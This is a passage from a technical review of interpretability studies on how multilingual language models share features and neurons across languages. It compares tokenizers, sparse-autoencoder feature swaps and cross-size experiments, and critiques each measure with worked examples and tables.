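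Tokenizers for fewer languages generally gave higher MEXA scores in layers 0 to 8, while scores in later layers were high with every tokenizer. English and German first reached a score of 0.90 at layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer, and at layers 12, 11 and 10 with the other three. This fits the idea that early layers assemble pieces into words, since a model given whole words has less to assemble. Chinese was a partial exception, scoring lower with the two-language tokenizer than with the five-language one.

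A better tokenizer also makes a better model, so von Rad and colleagues compared 80 training checkpoints while controlling for the model's quality in the second language. About three quarters of the tokenizer's effect on alignment remained. The tokenizer can therefore change cross-language similarity independently of model size, so comparing a small and a large model with different tokenizers cannot separate the effect of size from that of the tokenizer.

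Higher alignment did not help the models learn from the other language. The researchers compared each bilingual model with one that had seen the same amount of the second language but no English. On average, adding English made predictions in the second language about half a percent worse, and no tokenizer changed this effect by more than half a percentage point.

Von Rad and colleagues also measured neuron overlap, the Jaccard overlap between two lists, one for each language, of the neurons that mattered most for a fact. They chose the neurons using integrated gradients, a method that raises a neuron's activity from zero in small steps and adds up the estimated effect on the correct answer. Neuron overlap needs no learned dictionary, but it still needs a rule for which neurons to include, and a neuron can respond to several unrelated things.

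These models have about 90,000 MLP neurons, so two random lists of 100 would share 0.1 neurons on average. That baseline is far too low. Switching off the 100 most important neurons for a different fact reduced the log-likelihood of the correct answer by 3 to 7, and a reduction of 3 divides the probability by about 20. Switching off 100 random neurons reduced it by less than 0.02. Many of the important neurons must therefore help with facts in general, much as common features are active on most texts. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the overlap between lists for different facts.

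The five-language tokenizer raised this corrected overlap by 0.025 for German, 0.031 for French and 0.047 for Arabic compared with the 419-language one, but by only 0.001 for Chinese. To check that the neurons matter in both languages, the researchers calculated a transfer rate:

$$\text{CTR} = \frac{d_{\text{cross}} - b_{\text{cross}}}{d_{\text{own}} - b_{\text{own}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{cross}}$ is the damage to an answer in one language from switching off the neurons found in the other, and $d_{\text{own}}$ is the damage from switching off the neurons found in the same language. The $b$ terms are the damage from switching off neurons for a different fact. For French, the rate was 0.34 with the 419-language tokenizer and 0.56 with the two-language one. For Arabic, it was 0.10 and 0.33. In this case the overlap and the effect on answers changed together. A fixed list of 100 neurons would be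 harder to justify for models of different sizes, since it covers a smaller share of a larger model's neurons.

### When raw similarity and feature overlap disagree

Raw similarity and feature overlap both tend to be higher for related languages, and both are usually lower in the first layers than in the middle. They differ in the later layers. In von Rad and colleagues' models, MEXA stayed high until just before the end, while the feature overlap Karne measured between English and Russian peaked in the lower-middle layers. The two results are compatible, because a sentence's translation can remain its closest match even as language-specific features make up a larger share of the active features.

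The measures can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose two coordinates represent the meaning of an English sentence, $(a, b, 0, 0)$, and its French translation has the same values in the other two, $(0, 0, a, b)$. All sentence vectors have length 1, $a$ and $b$ are positive and vary between sentences, and the dictionary has one feature per coordinate. The last row adds a fifth coordinate with the value 10 in every sentence.

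| French vectors | Cosine similarity | MEXA | CKA | Jaccard overlap of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the English ones | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In separate coordinates | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| In separate coordinates, plus the constant | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

In the second row, English and French have identical geometry but no features in common. The separate models that Zhou and colleagues compared are a real case of similar geometry without shared directions. A multilingual model could in principle represent its languages this way inside one residual stream, so high CKA cannot confirm that they share features. A high MEXA score is somewhat better evidence, because retrieval fails when the two languages use unrelated directions, but it does not identify the features or show what they do. Researchers have to change the activations to find that out. Bogdanov and Huang compared CKA with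 causal tests of this kind.

Feature overlap can also be high while CKA is low, because CKA gives most weight to the directions that vary most, while a feature count weights weak and strong features equally. This could happen if two texts share 40 weak features but each also activates a few very strong language-specific features that vary from sentence to sentence.

Lindsey and colleagues reported only the feature counts for Haiku and 18L. Anthropic could calculate MEXA and unbiased CKA for both models on the same paragraphs without training another dictionary. If Haiku did clearly better at retrieval, it would be less likely that the gap in feature overlap came from the dictionaries alone. Equal scores would be informative only if both models scored well below the maximum, so the test would need paragraphs on closely related topics, where finding the right translation is harder.

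## Whether features counted as shared do the same work in both languages

Bogdanov and Huang swapped the strengths of shared features between languages in five small models to test whether the features have the same effect in both languages.

### Why one feature can have different effects

An active feature adds the same direction to the reconstruction in every language. But later layers process the whole residual stream, so the feature's effect on the output depends on what else the stream contains. A feature for "large" might promote "large" in an English sentence and "grand" in a French one. It might also have no effect in French because later layers use a different feature there.

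Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much a feature's effect on the output varies between prompts in Gemma 2 2B. They removed one active feature at a time in many prompts and recorded the change in the scores of all possible next tokens. Of 10,632 features associated with the country a city belongs to, only 25 changed the scores in a consistent direction when removed.

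A feature can keep the same function even when its effect on the output varies. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine features that were active throughout a labelling task, accuracy fell from 100% to 18%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 94% on average. A comparison between languages should therefore test whether the output stays appropriate to its context, not whether the same tokens become more likely.

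Some features hardly affect the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which track the text the model is reading, from output features, which promote particular tokens. Few features in Gemma 2 did both. Input features were concentrated in the first half of the model and output features in the last third, while features in the layers between scored low on both measures. So a feature could respond to the same thing in English and French without directly influencing the next word in either.

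### How the swap works

Bogdanov and Huang gave each model 250 grade-school maths problems, separately in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They kept a problem only if the model solved it in all six languages and wrote out its reasoning in a usable form. That left 202 problems for Qwen3 4B, 151 for Qwen3 1.7B, 137 for Gemma 3 4B, 63 for Phi-3-mini and 60 for Llama 3.2 3B. Only 15% of each model's problems were set aside for testing, which is nine for Llama, so the test samples are small.

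For each model they chose a range of layers with high CKA between languages, 78 layers in all. They trained a TopK sparse autoencoder with 128 active features on each one. A swap from German into English then has five steps:

1. Run the model on its English and German solutions to the same problem. Record the residual stream in one layer, at the same distance from the end of each solution.
2. Encode both vectors and find the set $S$ of features active in both.
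3. Give each feature in $S$ its German strength in place of its English one, and leave the other English features alone.
4. Decode the result, and add back the part of the English vector that the dictionary had failed to reproduce.
5. Put the new vector into the English run, let the later layers process it, and compare the next-token probabilities at the end of the solution with the original ones.

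Because the decoder is linear, steps 3 and 4 amount to

$$r_{\text{patched}} = r_{\text{English}} + \sum_{j \in S} \left(f_j^{\text{German}} - f_j^{\text{English}}\right) d_j$$

If a feature for subtraction has strength 5 in English and 4 in German, the swap moves the English vector one unit backwards along that feature's direction.

The formula also shows two ways a feature can pass the test without doing the same thing in both languages. If its strength is the same in both, the swap changes nothing, whatever the feature does. If later layers don't use the feature, changing its strength has no effect. So low disruption is consistent with a shared function, but it doesn't show that the feature has any function.

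Bogdanov and Huang measured the change in the output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For original probabilities $p$ and new probabilities $q$, it is

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero if nothing changes. If two tokens go from 80% and 20% to 60% and 40%, it is 0.09. Their main measure is the disruption per shared feature:

$$\frac{\overline{\text{KL}}_{\text{cross}} - \overline{\text{KL}}_{\text{same}}}{\overline{|S|}_{\text{cross}}}$$

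The numerator is the average divergence for swaps between languages minus the average for swaps within one language. The denominator is the average number of features swapped between languages. Lower values mean the features are more interchangeable.

### Shared fractions and disruption

| Model | Layers tested | Shared fraction | Disruption per shared feature, × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 | 87–96% | 8.5–25.9 |
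| Qwen3 1.7B | 11 | 11–62% | 8.1–46.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 14 | 13–51% | 5.0–17.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 20 | 1–17% | 2.9–10.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 4–6% | 3.9–18.2 |

In both Qwen models the shared fraction rose with depth, while the other models stayed within narrower ranges.

Features were not more interchangeable where a higher fraction of them was shared. Gemma shared by far the most, but swapping one of its features was typically more disruptive than swapping one of Phi's. Total disruption was also greatest where sharing was highest, averaging 1.58 in layers with a shared fraction above 60% (all of Gemma's and one of Qwen's), compared with 0.20 in layers below 15%. Part of that gap is unavoidable because a swap changes about 114 features at once in Gemma but only about 15 in a low-sharing layer.

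Dividing by the number of features does not fully solve this problem. Suppose swapping 10 features causes a disruption of 0.4, or 0.04 each. If the two languages share another 30 features with equal strengths, the total stays at 0.4 but the disruption per feature drops to 0.01.

Something like this may have happened in Qwen3 1.7B. Disruption per shared feature fell from 0.042 in layer 16 to 0.0085 in layer 26, but the number of shared features rose from about 15 to 80. Multiplying the two gives a total disruption of about 0.62 in layer 16 and 0.68 in layer 26, so the model's output was no less sensitive to the swap in the deeper layer.

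### A dictionary trained to find shared features

Bogdanov and Huang trained a second dictionary for each layer with an extra loss term. This term favors similar feature strengths for tokens from solutions to the same problem, in any language and at any position, and different strengths for tokens from different problems.

The extra term raised the shared fraction in layer 23 of Qwen3 4B from 17% to 41%, even though it changes only the dictionary, not the language model. A shared fraction therefore depends partly on what the dictionary was trained to do.

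The new dictionaries raised CKA between languages nearly everywhere, but disruption per shared feature fell consistently only in Qwen. It fell in all 25 Qwen layers, 7 of 20 Phi layers, 7 of 17 Llama layers and none of the 16 Gemma layers. Llama had the largest gains in CKA, up to 0.67, so even a large increase in similarity did not reliably make features more interchangeable.

Splitting the measure into its parts shows what changed. Each cell gives the average for the ordinary dictionaries, then for the new ones:

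| Shared fraction with the ordinary dictionary | Total disruption | Shared features | Disruption per shared feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 0.20 → 0.30 | 15 → 31 | 0.0124 → 0.0114 |
| 15–60% | 0.43 → 0.25 | 53 → 77 | 0.0080 → 0.0033 |
| Above 60% | 1.58 → 3.52 | 114 → 114 | 0.0138 → 0.0303 |

In the middle row, which consists mostly of Qwen layers, the total disruption fell, so the improvement is not only due to dividing by the number of features. In the first row, the total rose by half, and the measure improved only because it was divided by twice as many features.

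Bogdanov and Huang suggest that Gemma's ordinary dictionaries already capture everything its languages share, so the extra term adds nothing. That could explain why disruption did not fall, but not why it more than doubled.

Qwen's improvement may also come from the new dictionaries being less accurate. They typically reconstruct the model's activity with 1.5 to 2 times the error of the old ones. Step 4 of the swap puts back whatever the dictionary misses, so a less accurate dictionary can leave more of the original vector untouched. In layers 16 and 19 of Qwen3 1.7B, the error more than tripled. Those layers also had the model's largest reductions in disruption per feature, over 90%, although their shared fractions rose by only a few percentage points.

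### Swaps with other donors

To check that the swaps depend on the problem being solved, Bogdanov and Huang tried two other donors in seven layers. One was a solution to a different problem. The other kept the same shared features but shuffled the strengths among them. These are the disruptions per shared feature for the ordinary dictionaries, multiplied by 1,000:

| Model and layer | Same problem | Different problem | Shuffled strengths |
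|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, layer 29 | 8.8 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, layer 24 | 8.1 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 17 | 14.4 | 20.6 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 25 | 9.4 | 10.6 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 21 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 64.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, layer 3 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Phi-3-mini, layer 15 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

Across both kinds of dictionary, strengths from the same problem were less disruptive than strengths from a different problem in 25 of 28 comparisons, but many of the margins are small. In the two Qwen layers, strengths from a different problem were only 14% and 30% more disruptive, so most of what the shared features contribute probably has little to do with the particular problem. In Gemma, strengths from a different problem were slightly less disruptive than those from the same problem. The large effect of shuffling there mainly shows that each feature has its own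 typical strength.

The experiment has no useful same-language comparison, because its only such control swaps a solution with itself and so always shows zero disruption. Swapping between two different English solutions to the same problem would show how much disruption to expect without a change of language, much as Karne's English paraphrases show how much overlap to expect.

A mismatch of scale adds more uncertainty. Bogdanov and Huang trained the dictionaries on normalised activity, with each coordinate adjusted to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but gave them unadjusted activity in the main swaps. When they repeated some swaps with normalised activity, disruption per shared feature with the ordinary dictionaries rose about sixfold in one Qwen layer and ninefold in another, to well above the levels in the Llama and Phi layers. The new dictionaries still did better than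 the ordinary ones in Qwen, but they did worse in three of the four Llama and Phi layers.

The check produced no valid swaps for Gemma, and Bogdanov and Huang do not interpret this as evidence about the model. However, they define the shared fraction by the features found during swaps, so the 87–96% figure also appears to come from unadjusted activity. If a large part of Gemma's activity is the same on every token, much the same 128 features could be active on any text.

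### What the most widely shared features respond to

Bogdanov and Huang inspected widely shared features at the point just before the answer. These features mark the structure of a solution. Of the nine they describe, six respond to punctuation at the end of the reasoning, and none represents a quantity or an arithmetic operation.

That is expected at that point in a solution, but it also fits the comparison with other donors, in which Gemma shared about 90% of its active features whatever the problem. If the shared fraction is 0.90 both for solutions to the same problem and for solutions to different ones, the baseline correction $(f - f_0)/(1 - f_0)$ gives zero. If the fraction for the same problem is instead 0.92, the correction gives 0.20. Gemma's high shared fraction is therefore almost no evidence about whether it reasons with the same features in each language.

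Features for punctuation could also pass a swapping test. A full stop does much the same job in German as in English, so swapping the strengths of a full-stop feature between the two languages should do little harm. To find out whether the model uses the same reasoning in both languages, researchers would need to test features for quantities and operations separately, at the points in the solution where the model uses them.

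### Shared features with a demonstrated effect

Grammar provides better evidence of shared function. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* describes classifiers that detect concepts such as plural number or past tense from a model's activity. For each language and concept, the researchers found the 32 features that most influenced the classifier, then removed those that appeared on the lists for at least two languages. In Llama 3 8B, average accuracy fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of those features lowered it almost as far, to 64%.

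A classifier can depend on a feature that the model does not use, so the researchers also changed single features while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without affecting other grammatical properties. The interventions needed tuning for each language, and some features that mattered to the classifiers had little effect on the generated text.

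Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, found similar sharing without a sparse dictionary. They trained a single direction $a$ in one language to control a grammatical choice, such as "is" or "are" after "The man near the cabinet". With $b$ as the activity on the singular sentence and $s$ as the activity on the plural one, the intervention is

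$$b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$$

It replaces only the part of $b$ that lies along $a$, much like swapping one feature. Training selects the direction for its effect on the output, so it cannot pass the test just because it is inactive or irrelevant.

Directions learned in one language also worked in others for number agreement, pronoun gender and a type of embedded question. They had much less effect on unrelated words or on the other constructions. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar, and model size had no significant overall effect across four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters.

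There is comparable evidence for word meanings. *Separating Tongue from Thought (2024)* reports that Llama 2 7B translated words better when researchers replaced its activity for a concept with its average activity for that concept across several languages. *When Meanings Meet (2026)* points out that this replacement works only if the representation is independent of language and the model can use it to produce words in the output language. A failed replacement can therefore mean that the model shares the concept across its other languages but has not connected it to the output language.

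Translation seems to depend on at least one shared feature in each of two Gemma models. In each model, one feature had passed Nguyen and colleagues' earlier checks, and they tested it across 23 combinations of source, target and instruction language. In Gemma 2 2B, doubling the feature improved translations in every combination and removing it made them worse. For English to Chinese, the share of outputs that were not translations into Chinese fell from 36% to 22% when they doubled the feature and rose to 53% when they removed it. They tested features one at a time, so some of the 21 features that had little effect might still matter together, as the nine features in Hoang and colleagues' labelling task did.

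An overlap count can also miss features that would work in a language but are rarely prominent there. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, looked at maths problems a model solved in English but not in another language. They selected features that were strongest on at least one token of the English solutions but on no token of the failed attempts, and strengthened those features while the model worked in the other language.

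In Gemma 2 9B, strengthening the chosen features raised accuracy in Korean from 49.2% to 52.4%, or about 10 more problems out of 311, while strengthening random features lowered it to 46.8%. In Vietnamese, the chosen features raised accuracy from 48.2% to 51.8%, but random ones raised it to 52.3%. The Korean result is modest evidence that features from English solutions can help in another language. It does not show that these features were absent in Korean before, since a feature can be active without ever being the strongest on a token.

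## Comparisons across model sizes outside Claude

Outside researchers cannot rerun Anthropic's comparison of Claude 3.5 Haiku with 18L, but they can compare open models of known size. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on whether larger models share more across languages.

Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, analysed five models trained on the same English and Japanese text. Karne repeated the comparisons between English, Russian and Serbian in three sizes of Gemma 3. *Qwen-Scope* compares toxicity features in two sizes of Qwen3. Harrasse and colleagues trained their own small models with 4 and 12 layers. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, counted shared neurons instead of features in 20 open models. The table also includes the two Qwen3 models that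 Bogdanov and Huang compared.

| Study | Models | Held fixed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaba and colleagues | LLM-jp, five sizes from 150M to 3.7B | Training text, dictionary size, L0 | Share of the dictionary's features that respond strongly to both languages | Larger late rise in the middle layers of the largest model than of the smallest |
| Karne | Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B | Texts, dictionary size, low L0 | Jaccard overlap | Same ordering of the comparisons at every size, with no reported rise |
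| Karne | The same | The same | How often features shared by English and Russian are inactive in Serbian | 54%, 33% and 26% in a late layer |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 1.7B and 8B | Texts, features per residual-stream entry | Overlap of the top 10 toxicity features, and how well the English ones work in other languages | Both somewhat better in the 8B model |
| Harrasse and colleagues | 4-layer and 12-layer models, Llama 3.2 1B | Balanced languages in the dictionaries' training text | Entropy of feature activity across five languages | Flat across 4 layers, highest in the middle of the deeper models |
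| Chen and colleagues | 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families | Approximate size, within each group | Neurons shared by six languages, divided by the average number of other neurons per language | Higher in newer models of similar size |
| Bogdanov and Huang | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | Number of active features | Shared fraction | Similar at matching relative depths |

### The same dictionary size for every model

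LLM-jp is a Japanese project that develops open language models. Its five models in this comparison were trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, of which 950 billion were English and 592 billion Japanese. Most of the rest was code. For every layer of every model, Inaba and colleagues trained a TopK sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active on each token. They used equal amounts of English and Japanese Wikipedia text.

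They classified each feature by the language of the tokens on which it was strongest, without comparing translations. They found each feature's highest strength in a test set of 10 million tokens and collected all the tokens on which its strength exceeded 70% of that maximum. If more than 90% of those tokens were in English, they called the feature English, and they applied the same rule to Japanese. They called every other feature mixed.

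A mixed feature does not necessarily represent a meaning that the languages share. A feature that responds to random tokens is also mixed, because half of the test tokens are English and half are Japanese. Inaba and colleagues therefore calculated a second score, which they call monosemanticity:

$$R = 1 - \frac{H_{\text{semantic}}}{H_{\text{token}}}$$

$H_{\text{token}}$ is the entropy of the tokens that strongly activate a feature. $H_{\text{semantic}}$ is the entropy after grouping tokens with similar meanings. In the paper's example, a feature responds to "dog" 50% of the time, "cat" 40% and "hat" 10%. With base-10 logarithms, the token entropy is 0.41. Grouping "dog" and "cat" gives a semantic entropy of 0.14, so the feature's score is 0.66. A feature that responds to many unrelated tokens scores close to zero.

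Late in training, the share of mixed features in the middle layers rose less in the 150M model than in the 3.7B model. The smaller model's features were also less likely to have a consistent meaning across the two languages. Inaba and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at learning bilingual features. They describe and graph the difference but don't give percentages.

Both scores are necessary because the smaller model kept a relatively high share of mixed features in its lower layers. Those features had low monosemanticity, so they were probably responding to unrelated tokens. A researcher who counted mixed features there without checking their monosemanticity could conclude that the smaller model was more bilingual.

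However, the graphs show the two scores separately. If half of a layer's features are mixed and the average monosemanticity is 0.5, all the mixed features could score 0 and all the single-language features 1, and the layer would then have no features for shared meanings. The examples from the 3.7B model make this unlikely. One mixed feature responds to "assign" and its Japanese equivalent, and another to "ritual" and its equivalent. Counting the features that are both mixed and high in monosemanticity would show whether each of the five models has features for shared meanings.

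The 70% rule could also exaggerate the effect of size. Suppose a feature reaches a strength of 100 on English words and 65 on their Japanese equivalents. It counts as English, even if it is active equally often in both languages. If the corresponding feature in a larger model reaches 75 on the Japanese words, it probably counts as mixed. The larger model would then appear to have gained a bilingual feature, although the feature only responds somewhat more strongly to Japanese.

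As described earlier, if every model gets the same dictionary size, a larger model may have too many concepts for its dictionary. Features could then be mixed because the dictionary combines things that the model represents separately. Inaba and colleagues suspect something similar in the lowest layers, where the model has to distinguish about 100,000 vocabulary entries but the dictionary has only 32,768 features.

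Two of their observations make it less likely that this explains the whole result. In the lower layers, the smaller model had more mixed features without a consistent meaning. The middle layers of the two models behaved alike until about 4 billion tokens into training, although their dictionaries were the same size throughout. But the larger model may have kept gaining concepts after that point, so repeating the analysis with larger dictionaries would still be useful.

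Karne also used one dictionary size for all three Gemma 3 models. At every model size, changing the script preserved more of the active features than changing the language did. The features active on English sentences and on their Russian paraphrases overlapped well above the baseline, and overlap between English paraphrases stayed roughly flat across layers. The curves for the 1B model were noisier.

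Karne ran this comparison to check that the findings for the 27B model hold at other sizes. Finding the same ordering at each size wouldn't show that overlap rises with size, because that ordering can also appear in a model with much lower overlap, as it did in Llama 3.1 8B. Karne plots the curves for the three sizes together but gives no averages for the two smaller models, so the published text is not evidence for or against a rise.

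### Whether sharing extends to a third language

Karne gives figures by model size for the content-labelled features that English and Russian share. The miss rate is how often those features are inactive on the Serbian version of the sentence. This table averages the miss rates for the Cyrillic and Latin scripts, and all the labels come from Gemini Flash Lite.

| Depth in the model | 1B | 12B | 27B |
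|---|---|---|---|
| About a quarter | 14% | 23% | 20% |
| About half | 36% | 20% | 22% |
| About two thirds | 37% | 26% | 22% |
| About 85% | 54% | 33% | 26% |

In the late layer, features shared by English and Russian were inactive on the Serbian sentence about half the time in the 1B model and a quarter of the time in the 27B model. Most of the drop came between 1B and 12B. In the layer a quarter of the way through the model, these features were inactive least often in the 1B model, but that estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 8% to 27%).

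The improvement with model size was largely confined to Serbian. In the late layer, the miss rates in order of model size were 6%, 10% and 8% for English paraphrases and 14%, 14% and 13% for the original Russian sentences. Coarser features in the larger models could explain part of the improvement, because a broad feature is more likely to be active on any version of a sentence. But the larger models should then also have missed fewer English paraphrases than the smallest model, and they missed slightly more.

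That pattern would also appear if the 1B model were bad at Serbian. The larger models may only have learned to connect one more language to features they already had, and training a small model on more Serbian text might have the same effect.

The miss rate also does not measure how many features English and Russian share. A model with 5 shared features that all extend to Serbian would have a miss rate of zero. A model with 15, of which 12 extend, would have a miss rate of 20%, even though it would share more features across the three languages. Karne's measure therefore complements the overlap but cannot replace it.

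In the late layer, the gap between the two Serbian scripts grows with model size when measured as a ratio of miss rates, but hardly changes when measured in percentage points. The miss rate for Cyrillic was 1.18 times the rate for Latin script in the 1B model, 1.33 times in the 12B model and 1.36 times in the 27B model. The differences were 8.8, 9.4 and 8.0 percentage points respectively. The ratio rose because both miss rates fell by similar amounts.

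### Dictionaries that grow with the model

*Qwen-Scope* uses a different rule to match the dictionaries it compares. The Qwen team gave each model 16 features per layer for every entry in its residual stream. Qwen3 1.7B has 2,048 entries and about 32,000 features per layer, and Qwen3 8B has twice as many of both (4,096 and about 64,000).

The team used toxic and harmless texts in 13 languages. For each language and layer, they calculated how much more often each feature was active in toxic texts than in harmless ones:

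$$\Delta_f = P(\text{active} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{harmless})$$

The team counted a feature as active if its activation was above zero on any token. For each language, they listed the 10 features with the largest differences, then calculated the Jaccard overlap between the lists for every pair of languages.

Overlap was highest in the middle layers of both models and between related languages, especially European ones. It was somewhat higher and more stable in the 8B model. If doubling the dictionary splits features, as in Karne's test on a single model, the 8B model's larger dictionary should have lowered the overlap. The higher overlap is therefore modest evidence that the larger model shares more features across languages, though it may also have more than twice as many concepts to represent.

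With lists this short, one more shared feature changes the overlap considerably. Two lists of 10 that share 3 features have an overlap of 3/17, or 0.18. If they share 4, the overlap is 4/16, or 0.25. An average over 78 pairs of languages is more stable, but the pairs are not independent. Each language's list appears in 12 of them, so one unusual list would affect all 12.

The team also tested whether the features serve the same function across languages by using those found in English to classify texts in the other languages. A text counted as toxic if any of the selected features was active anywhere in it. The 8B model again did better and more consistently, and it performed best at deeper layers. Russian and French texts were among the easier to classify, while Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic texts were much harder.

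Both models detected toxicity in English with an F1 score above 0.90, so better detection in English is unlikely to explain the larger model's advantage in other languages. Better comprehension of those languages could explain it, as with Serbian in Gemma.

F1 scores need a baseline too. Half of the test texts were toxic, so a classifier that called everything toxic would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Its F1 score would be

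$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} = 0.67$$

even though it contained no information. An increase from 0.60 to 0.67 could mean only that the features had become active on more texts of every kind. The best score for each language also favours the deeper model slightly, because the team could choose from 36 layers instead of 28. They report an average for each layer as well, which avoids that problem.

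### Depth and the share of English

Larger models usually have more layers, and depth could affect where sharing occurs. In Harrasse and colleagues' 12-layer models (about 177.6 million parameters), the entropy score was low in the early layers, rose sharply towards the middle and fell again near the output. Llama 3.2 1B showed the same pattern. In their 4-layer models (about 68.5 million parameters), all layers had similar scores.

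The results suggest that a model needs a minimum size for the pattern to appear, but the models also differed in their training text. The 4-layer models were trained on translated versions of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and the 12-layer models were trained on web pages. Simple stories may need less specialised processing, so the difference could come from the text, the depth or the number of parameters. Training a 4-layer model on the web pages would show whether the text matters.

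The 4-layer models could also have a flat curve without sharing less, because with so few layers, one layer may have to assemble words and represent their meaning at the same time. The scores show how sharing is distributed across layers more clearly than how much sharing there is.

Harrasse and colleagues varied the language mixture while keeping the model size fixed, so the experiment is more informative about mixture than about size. English made up 20% to 90% of the training text, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese split the rest equally, which left each with 20% at most and 2.5% at least. The middle layers of the 12-layer models became multilingual with every mixture. The same happened in a model trained on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English, and its scores peaked in layers 5 and 6.

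In the Claude comparison, then, 18L could have developed features shared with Chinese even if its training data contained less Chinese, but it might have developed fewer of them. Harrasse and colleagues emphasise the shape of their curves, and two curves can both peak in the middle when one is much higher than the other. A change in rare features could also go unnoticed because frequent ones dominate their entropy score.

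They built their tokenizers from equal amounts of text in all five languages, regardless of the language mix in the model's training text, so a model trained mostly on English did not also have a tokenizer that favoured English. The two often occur together in ordinary models, and von Rad and colleagues found that the tokenizer alone can change the similarity between languages in early layers.

### More training at the same size

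Inaba and colleagues also analysed checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. In layer 14 of the 3.7B model, the share of mixed features started high, fell and then rose again:

| Tokens seen in training | Mixed features | Monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 400 million | Most features | Low |
| 400 million to 4 billion | Falling sharply | Rising |
| More than 4 billion | Rising again | High |

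The earliest features responded to random tokens. Features for one language came next, such as one for "give", "gave" and "given", and features for related words in both languages appeared later. The amount of training can therefore change how many features a model shares across languages, even when its size, architecture and dictionary size stay the same. If Haiku was trained on more text than 18L, that could have contributed to the gap between them.

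The checkpoints could also help separate the effect of size from that of general ability. A larger model usually predicts text better than a smaller one trained on the same number of tokens. Researchers could compare the finished 150M model with an earlier checkpoint of the 3.7B model that predicts text about equally well. If that checkpoint already had more bilingual features, the larger model's advantage would not come only from being better at predicting text.

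Inaba and colleagues tested whether the bilingual features are useful by copying activity from the finished 3.7B model into an earlier checkpoint of the same model, from about 40 billion tokens into training. They selected 5,000 features of one type in layer 14 and added them at a tenth of their usual strength. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Features added | Perplexity on English | Perplexity on Japanese |
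|---|---|---|
| None | 18.70 | 25.78 |
| English | 18.53 | 25.64 |
| Japanese | 18.65 | 25.33 |
| Mixed | 18.36 | 25.20 |

Mixed features helped more with English than English features did, and more with Japanese than Japanese features did. This is good evidence that many mixed features carry useful information. The result may also reflect how much activity each group adds, since the researchers matched the groups by number of features but not by total strength. They tested only the 3.7B model, so the result does not show whether mixed features are equally useful in a smaller one.

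### Newer models of the same size

Chen and colleagues also held size roughly constant, but they compared successive generations of the same series, such as Qwen1.5 7B, Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They define a neuron as any row or column in one of the model's parameter matrices, which includes more than the MLP neurons discussed earlier. A neuron counts as related to a language if removing it changes the output by more than a set threshold on every sentence in a sample of that language.

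The languages were English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German, with 1,000 web sentences for each. A neuron related to all six is shared. One related to a language but not to all six is exclusive, even if it is related to five of them. If $N_{\text{shared}}$ is the number of shared neurons and $\bar{N}_{\text{exclusive}}$ the average number of exclusive neurons per language, the ratio is

$$r = \frac{N_{\text{shared}}}{\bar{N}_{\text{exclusive}}}$$

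On average, shared neurons make up about $r/(1+r)$ of the neurons related to a language, so a ratio of 1 corresponds to 50% and a ratio of 2 to 67%. Shared and exclusive neurons each made up very roughly 0.3% of all neurons.

Within each group of similarly sized models, the ratio rose from one generation to the next, so sharing by this measure can increase without more parameters. Newer models usually differ from older ones in the amount, quality and language mixture of their training text, and any of these could explain the rise. The ratio also rose with scores on multilingual tests of knowledge and mathematics, with an average correlation of 0.92.

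One weak language can have a large effect on the ratio. Suppose each language has 100 related neurons, and five of the languages have 60 in common. If Swahili has only 20 of those 60, the ratio is 20/80, or 0.25. If the next generation learns from more Swahili text and Swahili now has 50 of the 60, the ratio is 50/50, or 1. The ratio has quadrupled even though the other five languages still share 60 neurons.

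The sentences were not translations of one another, and a neuron counted for a language only if it mattered on every sentence in that language, which excludes neurons for particular subjects. The remaining neurons resemble the features that are active on almost any text and raise the unrelated-text baseline. Newer models may rely more on general-purpose neurons in all six languages, but the result is weak evidence that they share more features for specific meanings.

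Chen and colleagues also compared the damage caused by removing each kind of neuron. For each language, they divided the increase in perplexity per shared neuron by the increase per exclusive neuron, then averaged and took a logarithm to get a language-agnostic score. They describe the score as low for Llama 3.2 1B, medium for Llama 3.2 3B and high for Llama 3.1 8B. The score therefore rises with model size, though the 8B model belongs to a different release from the other two.

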